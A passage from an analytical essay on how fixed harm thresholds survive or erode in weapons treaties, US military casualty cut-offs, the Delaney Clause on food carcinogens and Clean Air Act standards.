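The 1999 revision added a weighing of benefits, which should have won over many governments if its absence had been their main objection. But Daoust and colleagues, two of whom worked for the ICRC, acknowledged that the specific proposals were "not broadly accepted" at the 2001 meeting. The omission of benefits is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Doubts about the measurements, and about who would control the verdict, probably mattered as well.

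Both witnesses had an interest in opposing a numeric test, because it would have reduced their discretion. McClelland's job was to review the legality of the British forces' land equipment, and Parks carried out similar reviews for American special forces. But they also knew better than most people what a reviewer can find out about a weapon before it enters service, so their objections deserve more weight than a general complaint from a defence ministry would.

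Concern about nuclear weapons may have been another unstated reason for rejecting the limits. Coupland had written that three of the four criteria would apply to nuclear weapons because they cause burns and radiation sickness, but then set the subject aside. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council, each with a nuclear arsenal, sent experts to the 2001 meeting. Neither McClelland nor Parks lists nuclear weapons among the objections, so this explanation is a guess.

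Parks believed that stated reasons could hide other motives. Switzerland was promoting a numeric test for rifle ammunition, based on how far a bullet travels through soft tissue before it yaws, or turns sideways, which makes a larger wound. The proposal included an international testing centre at Thun. Parks told his audience that the Swiss were using humanitarian arguments to hide their real aim, which was to save an expensive ballistics range from closure after the Cold War. His technical objection was more persuasive. American 5.56-millimetre bullets begin to yaw after eleven or twelve centimetres on average, but about 15% do so earlier, and he accused the Swiss of treating these early cases as typical. By his account, the test would have outlawed French and probably Russian ammunition.

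That dispute was about whether a proxy was good enough, and it could be argued without mentioning military necessity. The Swiss test fared no better than the ICRC's criteria. By 2006, the UN convention to which Switzerland had brought its proposal had five protocols, none of them on rifle ammunition.

### What the ICRC kept

The SIrUS Project ended without a vote. Parks said that after the 2001 meeting the ICRC "reallocated its priorities" and let the project lapse. McClelland's account was more favorable. He wrote that governments had broadly welcomed the attention the project drew to medical evidence and to the duty to review weapons.

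That duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. A state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The article sets out no method for this. The ICRC published advice in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006), and experts from ten governments commented on the drafts.

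Most of the SIrUS criteria are still recognisable in Lawand and colleagues' guidance for weapons reviewers. Reviewers should consider the expected size of the wound, the likely death rate, and any disability or disfigurement specific to the weapon's design. If the weapon injures by means other than explosives or projectiles, they should also consider deaths in the field and in hospital, lasting changes to victims' minds or bodies, and whether a reasonably equipped medical facility could treat the injuries. Like the 1999 proposals, the guidance omits the 25% and 5% limits. Lawand and colleagues instead tell reviewers to weigh all the health factors against the weapon's intended military purpose or expected advantage.

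Using the numbers only to trigger closer review would have answered the objection about military necessity, but the ICRC's 1999 trigger was already a list of effects described in words. Governments later accepted a similar trigger, also without a numeric threshold. The 2001 experts agreed that weapons with unfamiliar effects need particularly rigorous review, and in 2003 another Red Cross conference, with governments taking part, encouraged states to give special scrutiny to weapons whose effects medical staff would not recognise.

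Governments do this weighing internally. Sweden set up a committee of legal, military, medical and technical experts in 1974. The committee decides by consensus and can warn the government about a weapon, but according to Daoust and colleagues it cannot stop production. In the United States, the reviewer is the chief lawyer of the military department acquiring the weapon. Some countries give their reviewers an effective veto, while others treat the review as advice. One state's finding that a weapon is illegal does not bind other states.

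The people who judge whether a weapon's benefit justifies its harm therefore often work for the organisation that wants to buy it. Kotowski and colleagues analysed a similar problem, in which the party with the best information about benefits also gains from exaggerating them. Many countries may not formally weigh benefit against harm at all. Additional Protocol I had 147 member states when Coupland wrote in 1998, but in its *Review of new weapons*, published after the guide, the ICRC could identify only a few countries with formal review procedures.

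## Treaty practice: which weapons limits lasted and which were abandoned

The governments that rejected the Red Cross's numeric injury limits had already agreed to ban several weapons outright. Some of their treaties contain numbers, but most of these describe the weapon, not the wounds it causes. Some of the bans have lasted better than others, and comparing them gives a rough test of whether a ban survives because it names a specific weapon or because armies had little use for that weapon.

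### Explosive bullets and the 400-gram line

In 1863 the Russian military invented a bullet that exploded when it hit something hard, mainly for blowing up ammunition wagons. By 1867 it had a version that would also explode in something soft, such as a human body, according to the notes in *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*. Russia then proposed a ban, and the states that met in St Petersburg in 1868 agreed that in wars among themselves they would not fire any projectile under 400 grams that explodes or carries inflammable material.

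According to the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, a military commission had fixed "the technical limits at which the necessities of war ought to yield" to humanity. The commission weighed military need against suffering once, during drafting, and afterwards anyone could apply the limit by weighing a projectile. Rifle bullets weighed a few tens of grams and artillery shells generally weighed more than the 400-gram limit, so armies kept their exploding shells. They gave up little that was useful against troops, since an ordinary bullet would usually put a man out of action. But they also had to give up the original explosive bullet, which was designed for use against wagons, because it was under the weight limit.

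The 1868 St Petersburg Declaration bans explosive projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Weight was a good proxy for anti-personnel use only while small explosive shells had no other use. Since the Second World War, air forces have fired 20-millimetre explosive shells, which weigh roughly 100 grams, at aircraft and vehicles, and other governments have not treated this as a breach. Lawyers now generally read the rule as a ban on bullets that explode inside people. The Declaration is still in force, with 36 parties, and the 400-gram limit has never been amended. The limit still counts as softened, because states found the forbidden shells useful and now accept them.

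### Blinding lasers

In October 1995 states added a protocol on blinding lasers to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the main treaty on inhumane weapons. The protocol forbids the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. It defines permanent blindness as an incurable loss of sight that leaves the victim, using both eyes, with vision worse than 20/200, which means being unable to make out at 20 feet what a normal eye can see at 200. This measure of injury resembles the criteria that the Red Cross published two years later.

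Governments probably accepted the ban on blinding laser weapons because it kept rangefinders, target designators and lasers aimed at enemy optics lawful, even if they blind someone incidentally. The drafters accounted for military need through these exceptions, and armies gave up a weapon that hardly any of them had in service. The ban depends on what a weapon's designers intended, so applying it doesn't require counting blinded soldiers.

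The laser ban has lasted a long time, but it has required very little of its members. No state had left the protocol by March 2025. SIPRI's *Conventional arms control and the regulation of inhumane weapons* describes Lithuania's departure from the cluster munitions treaty that month as the first withdrawal from any humanitarian arms control treaty.

### Mines and cluster munitions

The 1997 mine ban, often called the Ottawa treaty, required more of its members, because armies had used anti-personnel mines for over a century. It covers mines that explode when a person touches or approaches them, but not mines designed for vehicles. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, keep or transfer the banned mines. The ban applies regardless of casualty rates, and the treaty allows no reservations.

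The Ottawa mine ban treaty has no exception for military need, partly because its sponsors did not wait for the states most likely to insist on one. UN talks on mines had required every state's agreement and had produced only modest limits, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed those talks by inviting governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a complete ban, and 122 signed in December 1997. Russia and China stayed out, as did the United States, which argued that it still needed mines on the Korean peninsula, as Abramson (2026) recounts in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. Each government therefore weighed its military need for mines when it decided whether to join. Finland and Poland, which both border Russia, did not become members until 2012.

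Cluster munitions are bombs, shells or rockets that open in the air and scatter smaller explosives. Many of these fail to go off and then kill people years later, as mines do. At a conference in Oslo, a group of states committed themselves to banning cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians", a phrase that could have led to a limit on casualties or on duds. The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) contains an engineering definition instead. It covers munitions that scatter explosive submunitions weighing under 20 kilograms each, but it exempts a weapon that meets all of these conditions:

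1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
3. Each is designed to detect and engage a single target.
4. Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
5. Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

The exemption allows anti-tank shells owned by some European armies, which carry two sensor-guided submunitions of about six kilograms each. A shell with ten would be illegal even if all of them always exploded. The treaty's numerical limits are proxies for harm, because a few heavy submunitions that find their own targets should endanger a smaller area and leave fewer duds. Members gave up older cluster munitions, which saturate an area with small bomblets. Mines Action Canada (2026) reported that by September 2026, 42 members had destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million submunitions. These weapons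 averaged about 120 submunitions each, far above the treaty's limit.

The United States did not join the Convention on Cluster Munitions and instead tried to limit the harm the weapons cause. In June 2008 its defence secretary, Robert Gates, ordered that after 2018 American forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded. In November 2017, thirteen months before the deadline, the Pentagon dropped the limit because too few replacements were available, as theory would predict. It let commanders go on approving the older weapons.

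### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty on 6 March 2025, according to Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). The president's office had argued that the legal restrictions limited the country's defence and weakened deterrence, and parliament voted 103 to 1 to leave, as Via Baltica's *Lithuania* reported.

Twelve days after that exit, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the mine ban as well. They said that threats to the NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly, and that they wanted "flexibility and freedom of choice" for their forces (Liang, 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). On 1 April, Finland said it also intended to leave. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February.

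On the eve of Poland's exit, its prime minister, Donald Tusk, said that Poland would be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours if a threat emerged. A deputy defence minister had already said that the country would make anti-personnel mines for the first time since the Cold War (Erling, Florkiewicz and Charlish, 2026, *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit*). The four ministers had revised their estimate of the benefit of mines, but had not argued that mines were less harmful than people had thought in 1997.

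Ukraine cannot leave the Mine Ban Treaty while it is at war. Withdrawal takes six months, and a state that is at war when the six months end remains a member until the war is over. In July 2025 Ukraine told the other members that it was suspending the treaty. They replied in December that the treaty does not allow suspension, but Ukraine still considers it suspended. The wartime rule keeps states from leaving when they are most tempted to use mines. Ukraine remains a member because of it, but the rule has not stopped Ukrainian forces from using mines since 2022, according to Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025).

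No other state had left either treaty by the latest counts. The mine ban had 166 members before the five exits, and Global Rift counted 162 in December 2026, so one more state has presumably joined. The cluster munitions treaty had 112 members in September 2026.

### The case against leaving

Critics of the withdrawals questioned the military benefit of mines as well as stressing the harm, so they defended an absolute ban with the kind of weighing it was meant to make unnecessary. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that mines have limited military utility and that leaving the treaty was highly unlikely to give the countries a significant advantage. At the members' meeting in December 2025, some delegations rejected any claim of military utility when set against the human harm.

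The harm falls largely on the country that lays the mines. Human Rights Watch pointed out that people in Finland and Poland still ask the authorities to clear explosives left from the Second World War. A group of 101 Nobel laureates, including former Polish president Lech Wałęsa, warned that withdrawal would endanger civilians and weaken the norm. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and at least 84% were civilians. Commenting on Lithuania's earlier exit, the ICRC noted that nearly half of the casualties from cluster munition remnants in 2023 were children.

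The humanitarian argument against mines is strong, but the claim that they are of little use is harder to accept. Ukraine's foreign ministry says Russia's mass use of mines gave it an "asymmetric advantage", and Ukraine has laid its own despite the diplomatic consequences. That war has been long and fought over fixed lines, so its lessons may apply less to a sudden attack on Estonia. Still, the governments that left the treaty will have to live with any mines they lay, which gives them a reason not to overestimate the benefit.

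### Named objects or low value

All four treaties name specific objects, so that feature cannot explain why some members left and others stayed. The mine ban allows a better comparison because its wording is the same for every member. The five members that withdrew were only 3% of the total, but they were among just seven that had a land border with Russia in 2025, not counting Russia's ally Belarus. Of the other two, Ukraine has stopped applying the treaty and Norway remains fully committed.

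The same countries had once made sacrifices to comply. Finland finished destroying a million mines in 2015, and Poland destroyed a slightly larger stock by 2016. The treaty had not changed when they left, but a Russian invasion had come to seem more likely, and mines had become more valuable to them.

Norway doesn't fit this explanation neatly. Its border with Russia is short and remote, so mines may be less useful there than in Poland. Or its government, which launched the talks that led to the cluster munitions treaty, may care more about preserving such bans. One country is too little evidence to tell which reason is right.

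Lithuania's first exit also fits poorly with a simple version of the theory. Human Rights Watch (2025) found little evidence that Lithuania or its neighbours held significant stocks of cluster munitions, or had the doctrine and training to use them. Lithuania left the treaty to regain the option of using them. A government's decision seems to depend on how useful it expects a weapon to be in the war it fears, whether or not it already has stocks. Outsiders can hardly measure that expectation.

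For cluster munitions, at least, recent wars provide some separate evidence of military value. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine all used them between mid-2025 and mid-2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026). Yet 112 states remain in the treaty banning them. Most of these states are not preparing for a war in which they would want to saturate a large area with bomblets, so staying in the treaty tests their commitment only mildly.

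On balance, the military value that states expect from a weapon explains withdrawals from treaties better than the form of the ban does. Naming the banned object probably still helps a ban get started, because states can agree on what a mine is, for example. It also makes breaches easier to see. Destroying stocks protects a ban for a while too. Poland, for example, must now rebuild an industry before it has enough mines for its border.

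### What membership records leave out

Ukraine belongs to the mine ban but uses mines. The United States does not belong, but according to Abramson it has used them only once in recent decades, in an isolated incident in Afghanistan in 2002. Membership is therefore a poor guide to whether either country uses mines, but it does indicate how easily a country can change its policy. Poland needed a vote in parliament and six months' notice to leave the treaty, while the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, set aside his country's limits on mines with a memo dated 2 December 2025.

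The cluster munitions treaty has a cleaner record. No member is confirmed to have used the weapons since states adopted the treaty in 2008. But the states that most wanted them stayed out, so members would have gone some of those years without using them even without a treaty. A member may also have used them without being identified. Someone used cluster munitions in northern Mali, which is a member, in May 2026, and investigators could not establish who.

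Destroyed stockpiles are better evidence of compliance because destruction costs money and is hard to reverse, but the totals cover only the stocks that governments declared.

### A number for civilian deaths

Neither these treaties nor the general law on attacks sets a maximum number of civilians an attack may kill. Additional Protocol I forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", a test lawyers call *proportionality*. The test depends on what the attacker knew or should have known beforehand, not on how many people died. Just Security, an online law journal, described it as highly subjective in practice, because it compares two unlike things that are both hard to measure.

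For about seventeen years the US military used numerical limits alongside that test, and by 2011 it called them *non-combatant casualty cut-off values*. They originated in a missed chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar on 7 October 2001, the first day of the American war in Afghanistan. A drone crew identified Omar, but a military lawyer refused permission to fire because the four people around him might have been civilians, and he drove away. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel who ran the drone cell, told the trade newspaper Defense Daily that commanders later met to agree on numbers in advance. The limits were supposed to give commanders more freedom, since a general with a limit of six could fire without a debate if four bystanders were present.

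In the system that developed, a proposed strike went through these steps:

1. Analysts established with reasonable certainty that the target was military.
2. They looked for civilians and protected buildings within range of the weapon's effects.
3. If they found any, they tried to spare them with a more precise weapon, a delayed fuse or a different direction of attack.
4. If civilians were still at risk, they estimated how many the strike would kill or injure, using population density, the type of building, the time of day and current intelligence.
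5. The commander judged whether that harm would be excessive. If so, the strike was illegal.
6. If the strike was lawful, the commander compared the estimate with the cut-off value. Above it, the decision went to someone more senior.

The cut-off was therefore a trigger threshold, above which a strike needed higher approval, whereas the legal test can prohibit a strike. If the cut-off is five, a strike expected to kill three civilians in order to kill one minor fighter falls below it but may well be illegal. A strike expected to kill twenty civilians would need higher approval, but it may be lawful if it would stop an imminent massacre. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) required commanders to use the estimating method when they judged proportionality, so both decisions relied on the same forecast.

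The limit on expected civilian casualties varied by war and by target. It was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration, until commanders received looser rules at the end of 2016. Gersten gave a limit of 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. Civilian deaths were still possible under a limit of zero, because officials could approve strikes expected to exceed it. In the war against Islamic State, a strike expected to cause a single civilian casualty could require approval from the president or the defence secretary, according to Major R. Scott Adams in the *Harvard National Security Journal*.

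Adams complained that approval could take days when the crew had minutes. In his hypothetical, a bomber damages a weapons store and wounds a fighter, whom American policy then counts as a non-combatant. A second strike would now exceed a cut-off of zero, so the bomber goes home and other fighters carry off the weapons. A threshold that only triggers a requirement for approval has the effect of a ban if approval takes longer than the target stays in place.

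Asking for approval could also become a formality. Gersten recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, then the regional commander, to ask for a value of 15. Each time, Austin told him to do what he thought best.

David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that the zero standard went far beyond what the law required and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. By his reasoning, a strike that kills some civilians may save others, so a limit on civilian deaths could in principle increase them. The Pentagon removed the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018 because, a spokesman said, it had not found the values "effective or useful".

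Supporters of the cut-off thought it made commanders consider civilians at all. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch called it a "forcing mechanism" for discussing civilian harm. Chris Woods, who directed the monitoring group Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower cut-offs led to less civilian harm. But, as Adams noted, commanders usually chose low cut-offs where winning civilian support was a priority, so they may have been more careful there anyway.

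Marc Garlasco, who had worked on targeting for the Iraq invasion, doubted the estimates of civilian deaths. His team had relied on old census figures, and he said the military did not check its predictions against the actual deaths. In March 2017 an American bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul set off explosives inside the building and killed more than 100 civilians. The officer who approved the strike did not know the civilians were there, and no cut-off, however low, can account for deaths that the estimate misses.

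The Pentagon abolished the term but kept part of the practice. According to Just Security, the rank of the officer who may approve a strike still depends on how many civilian casualties the rules of engagement allow.

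## Legislation and court cases: the zero-cancer rule for food additives

The Pentagon could abolish its casualty cut-offs by rewriting its own doctrine. An agency has less freedom when a statute sets the limit, because only the legislature can change it and outsiders can ask a court to enforce it. The Delaney Clause, which the US Congress enacted in 1958, is about as strict as a statutory limit can be. It bars any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, at any dose and no matter how useful it is.

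### A threshold of zero

After James Delaney, a New York congressman, led an inquiry into chemicals in food, the FDA allowed small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. Delaney wanted the door to such chemicals "slammed shut and locked", according to the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court's ruling on the clause, *Les v. Reilly* (1992). The health department objected that a special rule about one disease was unnecessary, since the same bill already required additives to be safe. *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated* (Turner, 1998) recounts that the department dropped its objection in the two weeks before the House debate.

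Under the clause, officials cannot treat an additive as safe "if it is found to induce cancer" when people or animals eat it, or in other appropriate tests. Scientists may argue about whether a test was appropriate or whether the additive caused the tumours, but once they decide that it did, neither the size of the risk nor the value of the additive matters. Congress applied the same rule to colours in 1960 and to animal drugs in 1968.

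Congress chose zero because scientists did not know how to set a safe dose of a carcinogen. The health secretary, Arthur Flemming, testified in 1960 that no one could tell him how to set one, and he promised to ask Congress for more discretion when someone could. The D.C. Circuit's appeals ruling in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) quotes this testimony at length. It also cites evidence that some members of Congress thought a ban on cancer-causing dyes would deprive the public of very little. Delaney himself said that colours had "no value at all, except so-called eye appeal". For colours, at least, Congress had made a rough judgement about benefits before it told the agency to ignore them.

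The clause became stricter over time, although its wording stayed the same, because laboratories could detect smaller traces of carcinogens. A chemist who can detect nothing below one part per million will miss a carcinogen present at one part per billion. By the 1990s, laboratories could sometimes measure pesticides in parts per trillion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation*, and would have found the same trace easily. Better instruments do not tighten a nonzero limit, such as 87 decibels, in this way. Toxicologists were also testing more chemicals. A cosmetics industry group told the D.C. Circuit that scientists knew of four human carcinogens in 1958 and 37 by 1978, along with more than 500 substances that cause cancer in animals.

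### Saccharin

In March 1977, the FDA announced that it would ban saccharin because rats fed very large doses had developed bladder tumours. The agency had already banned cyclamate, the main alternative, so saccharin was the only artificial sweetener left on the American market. People with diabetes, dieters and the soft drink industry protested. That November, Congress suspended the ban for 18 months and required a warning label instead. It then renewed the suspension repeatedly.

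Researchers later concluded that saccharin causes these tumours through a process in rats that does not apply to people. In 2000 the government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens and Congress removed the warning label. But Congress had already softened the clause in 1977, when the rat studies still looked alarming, by replacing a ban with a label because people wanted the product. If it had waited for the later evidence before acting, the clause would count as "kept" for saccharin, because only the estimate of harm would have changed.

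Congress had made an earlier exception in 1962, when it allowed farmers to give livestock cancer-causing drugs if the drugs did not harm the animals and approved tests found no residue in the meat. Lawyers call it the DES proviso, after a growth hormone used in cattle. Both times, Congress exempted something people valued and left the general rule unchanged.

### Pesticides on raw and processed food

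Pesticides caused a longer dispute because two different rules applied to them. Under a 1954 law, the government set limits for residues on raw crops by weighing the health risk against the need for "an adequate, wholesome, and economical food supply". The 1958 law treated some residues in processed food as additives, so the Delaney Clause applied to them.

Both rules could apply when processing concentrated a residue. Suppose the limit for a cancer-causing fungicide on raw grapes is 2 parts per million and a grower's grapes contain 0.5. Drying them into raisins triples the concentration to 1.5. The statute allowed this because a residue could pass into processed food as long as it stayed within the limit for the raw crop. But EPA, which took over these decisions from FDA in 1970, required separate approval whenever processing raised the concentration at all, as Bauer explains in *The Food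 Quality Protection Act of 1996* (1997). The clause barred that approval for carcinogens. EPA would then refuse to allow the fungicide on raw grapes as well, since a farmer can't always know which grapes will become raisins.

Some of the severity therefore came from EPA's own policies. When FDA ran the system, it had exempted residues below the limit for raw food, and Turner argues that the clause never banned all traces of carcinogenic pesticides in processed food.

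EPA asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to study the effects. The council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987) estimated the cancer risk from 28 pesticides and compared several rules. A zero rule for processed foods and the crops they came from would remove 55% of the risk. A limit of one cancer per million people over a lifetime, applied to each pesticide on each crop, would remove 98% and cancel only 32% of the permitted uses. The zero rule would remove less risk because the other 45% came from foods that EPA considered to have no processed form, including meat, milk and many fruits and vegetables.

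The Council warned that the figures were rough. It assumed that every food contained the maximum legal residue, and it expected the real reductions to be smaller once regulators took benefits into account, but it expected the ranking to hold. It is hard to blame the clause's failure on its neglect of benefits, because the one-in-a-million limit ignored them too. That limit did better because it covered more foods and concentrated on the larger risks.

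The clause also protected old pesticides from new competitors. EPA had refused some uses of weakly carcinogenic pesticides under the clause, but as of 1987 had never used it to cancel an existing approval. Approvals from before 1978 accounted for about 90% of the estimated risk. A new fungicide that was slightly carcinogenic could therefore be kept off the market even if it was much safer than the one farmers already used. The clause was meant to lower cancer risk, but it left out the reduction in risk from replacing the older fungicide.

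Cancelling old products one at a time might not have reduced the total risk. The Council calculated that banning one fungicide could increase it if farmers switched to a riskier one.

### The courts refuse an exception for tiny risks

FDA and EPA both tried to solve the problem without Congress by relying on *de minimis*, the legal principle that trivial matters can be disregarded.

In 1986, the FDA approved two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although both had caused cancer in laboratory animals. A scientific panel had estimated that a user's lifetime cancer risk was at most one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. For comparison, the D.C. Circuit cited an estimate that eating one peanut with the permitted level of aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould, every 250 days carries a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million.

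If all of the roughly 240 million Americans then alive had faced these worst-case risks, the red dye would have caused about 27 cancers over their lifetimes. The orange dye would have had about a one in 80 chance of causing a single case. FDA wanted to exempt any additive with a risk below one in a million, which on the same assumption could mean up to 240 cases per additive. That many cases would be harder to dismiss as trivial, although the panel had deliberately chosen assumptions that would overstate the risk.

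The D.C. Circuit accepted that the risks were trivial but ruled against FDA, "with some reluctance". In 1960, witnesses had asked Congress to let scientists approve minute amounts of a carcinogen, and the House committee had refused. The judges also noticed that the clause could make cosmetics more dangerous. A company barred from using a carcinogenic dye with a risk of one in 20 million might switch to a dye that was poisonous in some other way, with a risk of one in ten million. The judges found no sign that anyone had pointed this out to Congress, but they held that only Congress could correct the mistake.

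EPA's attempt also failed. In 1988 it announced that it would tolerate negligible cancer risks from pesticides, and it kept its approvals for benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin in certain processed foods. The agency cited the Council's study in its defence. The Ninth Circuit set aside EPA's decision in 1992, writing, "If there is to be a change, it is for Congress to direct." The court noted that Aramite, the chemical that had prompted the clause, was a pesticide.

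Schauer's argument about authority fits both rulings. The judges largely accepted that the agencies' policies might be more sensible than the clause, but they thought the agencies had no right to adopt them.

### What Congress did in 1996

The Ninth Circuit's ruling did not remove the pesticides at once. In 1994 GAO, Congress's auditing agency, reported that EPA had proposed to revoke the approvals for processed food but had not yet revoked the matching limits for raw crops. EPA then settled a lawsuit by California and several public interest groups by agreeing to a schedule for revoking every approval that conflicted with the clause. James Wilson of Resources for the Future, a Washington think tank, wrote in its magazine *Resources* that strawberries had been about to become scarce and very expensive because growers depended on the fungicides.

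The Food Quality Protection Act passed in the summer of 1996, by 417 votes to none in the House and without objection in the Senate. It made four main changes to the rules on residues:

1. It removed pesticide residues from the legal definition of a food additive, so the Delaney Clause no longer applied to them.
2. It created one safety standard for raw and processed food.
3. It added a tenfold safety margin for infants and children, unless reliable data showed that a different margin would be safe. This applies to harms that have a safe dose.
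4. It gave EPA ten years to review every existing limit.

Congress did not change the wording of the clause, although newspapers reported that it had repealed it. A separate bill that year would have replaced the clause with a negligible-risk test for food additives, colours and animal feed, but the bill never reached a committee vote.

Commentators disagreed about what kind of standard had replaced the clause for pesticides. Bauer called it a risk-benefit standard. Weinstein, Holmstead and colleagues, who included the general counsel of the pesticide makers' association, wrote in *The Food Quality Protection Act* (1998) that it generally does not allow EPA to consider benefits and seemed stricter overall than the old system.

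The statute's wording supports Weinstein and colleagues. Under the U.S. Code, EPA may allow a residue only if it is "safe", meaning there is a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result from aggregate exposure", which covers food and other sources such as drinking water. The statute sets no numerical limit on cancer risk, but the House committee wrote in its report that it expected EPA to keep treating a lifetime risk of one in a million as negligible.

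EPA may consider a pesticide's benefits only under an exception. It may keep or modify an existing limit that fails the safety test if the pesticide protects consumers from a greater health risk, or if losing it would significantly disrupt the domestic food supply. The exception covers only harms with no known safe dose, such as most cancers, and EPA cannot use it to set a limit for a new pesticide. The yearly risk may not exceed ten times the normally permitted level, and the lifetime risk may not exceed twice that level. Over a 70-year life, a residue at the yearly maximum would reach the lifetime maximum in 14 years. The exception therefore gives farmers time to find a substitute but does not let a valuable pesticide stay at a high risk indefinitely. Wilson predicted that manufacturers would rarely, if ever, use it.

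Bauer's label fits the exception but not the rule. The standard is a health test with a narrow and capped allowance for benefits.

For processed food, the 1996 Act loosened the fixed limit on cancer risk from zero to about one in a million. Cost was at least part of the reason, since evidence that many of the risks were tiny had been available for nine years, but Congress acted when EPA was about to cancel the pesticides. For raw crops, Congress did the opposite of what we would expect from the claim about thresholds, replacing a balancing test that had lasted since 1954 with a fixed limit on harm. The original bill would have let EPA accept larger risks if they were "not unreasonable" relative to the benefits. The Clinton administration objected, and Congress left that provision out.

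The pesticide industry could accept this because a risk limit of one in a million, unlike zero, left most of its products in use. In 1998, farmers and manufacturers protested when EPA staff considered revoking the permitted residue levels for all organophosphates, a large class of insecticides. Vice President Al Gore then told EPA to act with "due regard for the needs of our Nation's agricultural producers", according to Weinstein and colleagues. Congress had largely excluded the benefits of pesticides from the standard, but those benefits could still affect how EPA applied it.

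### Red No. 3 and the clause today

The clause still covers food additives and colours, and FDA applies it even to substances that it considers harmless to people. In 2018 the agency withdrew approval for several artificial flavours after environmental and consumer groups petitioned it. FDLI's *Food Additive Reform*, which favours reconsidering the clause, says that FDA went to great lengths to show that the flavours posed no public health risk even as it banned them.

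Red No. 3, a dye used in sweets and baked goods, stayed legal in food longer. FDA refused to approve it for cosmetics in 1990 because it caused cancer in rats. In 1992 the agency announced that it intended to revoke the approval for food and swallowed medicines too, but it took no action, according to Devine News' *FDA revoked authorization for Red Dye No. 3 this year*. The dye remained legal in food for over thirty years after FDA rejected it for cosmetics.

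Advocacy groups petitioned FDA in 2022, and in January 2025 FDA revoked the remaining approvals of Red Dye No. 3 "as a matter of law". Mondaq's *FDA Revokes Authorization for the Use of Red Dye No. 3* explains that the dye causes tumours in male rats through a hormonal mechanism specific to them. Food manufacturers have until 15 January 2027 to stop using the dye, and makers of swallowed medicines have until 18 January 2028, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Announces Revocation of Authorization* (2025).

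FDA most recently used the clause in November 2026, when it revoked its approval of methylene chloride, a solvent, in inks for marking fruit and vegetables. The revocation takes effect on 11 January 2027. On the same day, FDA will end the use of three solvents, including methylene chloride, in making certain food colours, but Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Revokes Authorizations for Certain Chemicals Used in Food Color Additives* (2026) attributes that decision to the industry having already stopped using them.

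Outside groups prompted the bans on the flavours, the ink solvent and Red No. 3. FDA could go decades without banning the dye, but once someone had filed a petition and the evidence of cancer in animals was clear, earlier court rulings barred it from refusing on the ground that the risk was small. A fixed threshold may last longer if outsiders can force an agency to apply it.

### Comparing outcomes under one statute

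The same prohibition applied to dyes, saccharin and pesticides, so its wording cannot explain why Congress treated them differently. Congress left the ban on carcinogenic dyes in place, and manufacturers had other dyes. It intervened for saccharin, which had no legal substitute, and for pesticides, when growers were about to lose fungicides they could not easily replace. This fits the prediction that a prohibitive threshold lasts where it rules out little of value.

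One weakness of the comparison is that valuable products also tend to have well-organised defenders. Soft drink companies and fruit growers could lobby Congress in a way that the makers of one orange dye could not. The history of one statute, with only a handful of disputes, is too little evidence to separate the effects of a product's value from those of its sellers' power, or to show how often fixed thresholds fail.

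The Delaney clause has ignored benefits for 68 years and still forbids new carcinogenic additives, so leaving out benefits does not always destroy a threshold. But the clause is not a strong counterexample, because Congress made an exception when the lost benefit was large and visible. Other losses may have been large without anyone noticing. A company whose new preservative causes tumours in rats has little reason to ask FDA for approval, and nobody can lobby to keep a product that was never sold.

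## Legislation and court cases: limits on air pollution and vehicle emissions

Congress could be strict about food dyes because manufacturers had other dyes. A limit that ignores benefits is harder to apply to air pollution, which nearly every car, power station and steelworks in the United States produced in 1970. The Clean Air Act of that year nevertheless required EPA to set several kinds of limit on health grounds. Some of these limits are stricter today than ever. Others were worded almost identically, but Congress replaced them after twenty years.

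### The national air quality standards

The strongest fixed harm thresholds still in force are the national air quality standards, which limit the amounts of six common pollutants in outdoor air. The EPA must make each standard strict enough to protect people's health and then add "an adequate margin of safety".

The leading case on those words is the Supreme Court's *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001). Trucking companies, other businesses and three states had challenged new limits on ozone and on fine particles, which are small enough to lodge deep in the lungs. They argued that a very strict limit could close whole industries and that the resulting poverty would itself make people ill. Justice Antonin Scalia conceded that this was "unquestionably true", but wrote that Congress had known it in 1970 and had dealt with it elsewhere in the act. He concluded that EPA therefore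 could not consider cost when setting the limits, and the other eight justices agreed.

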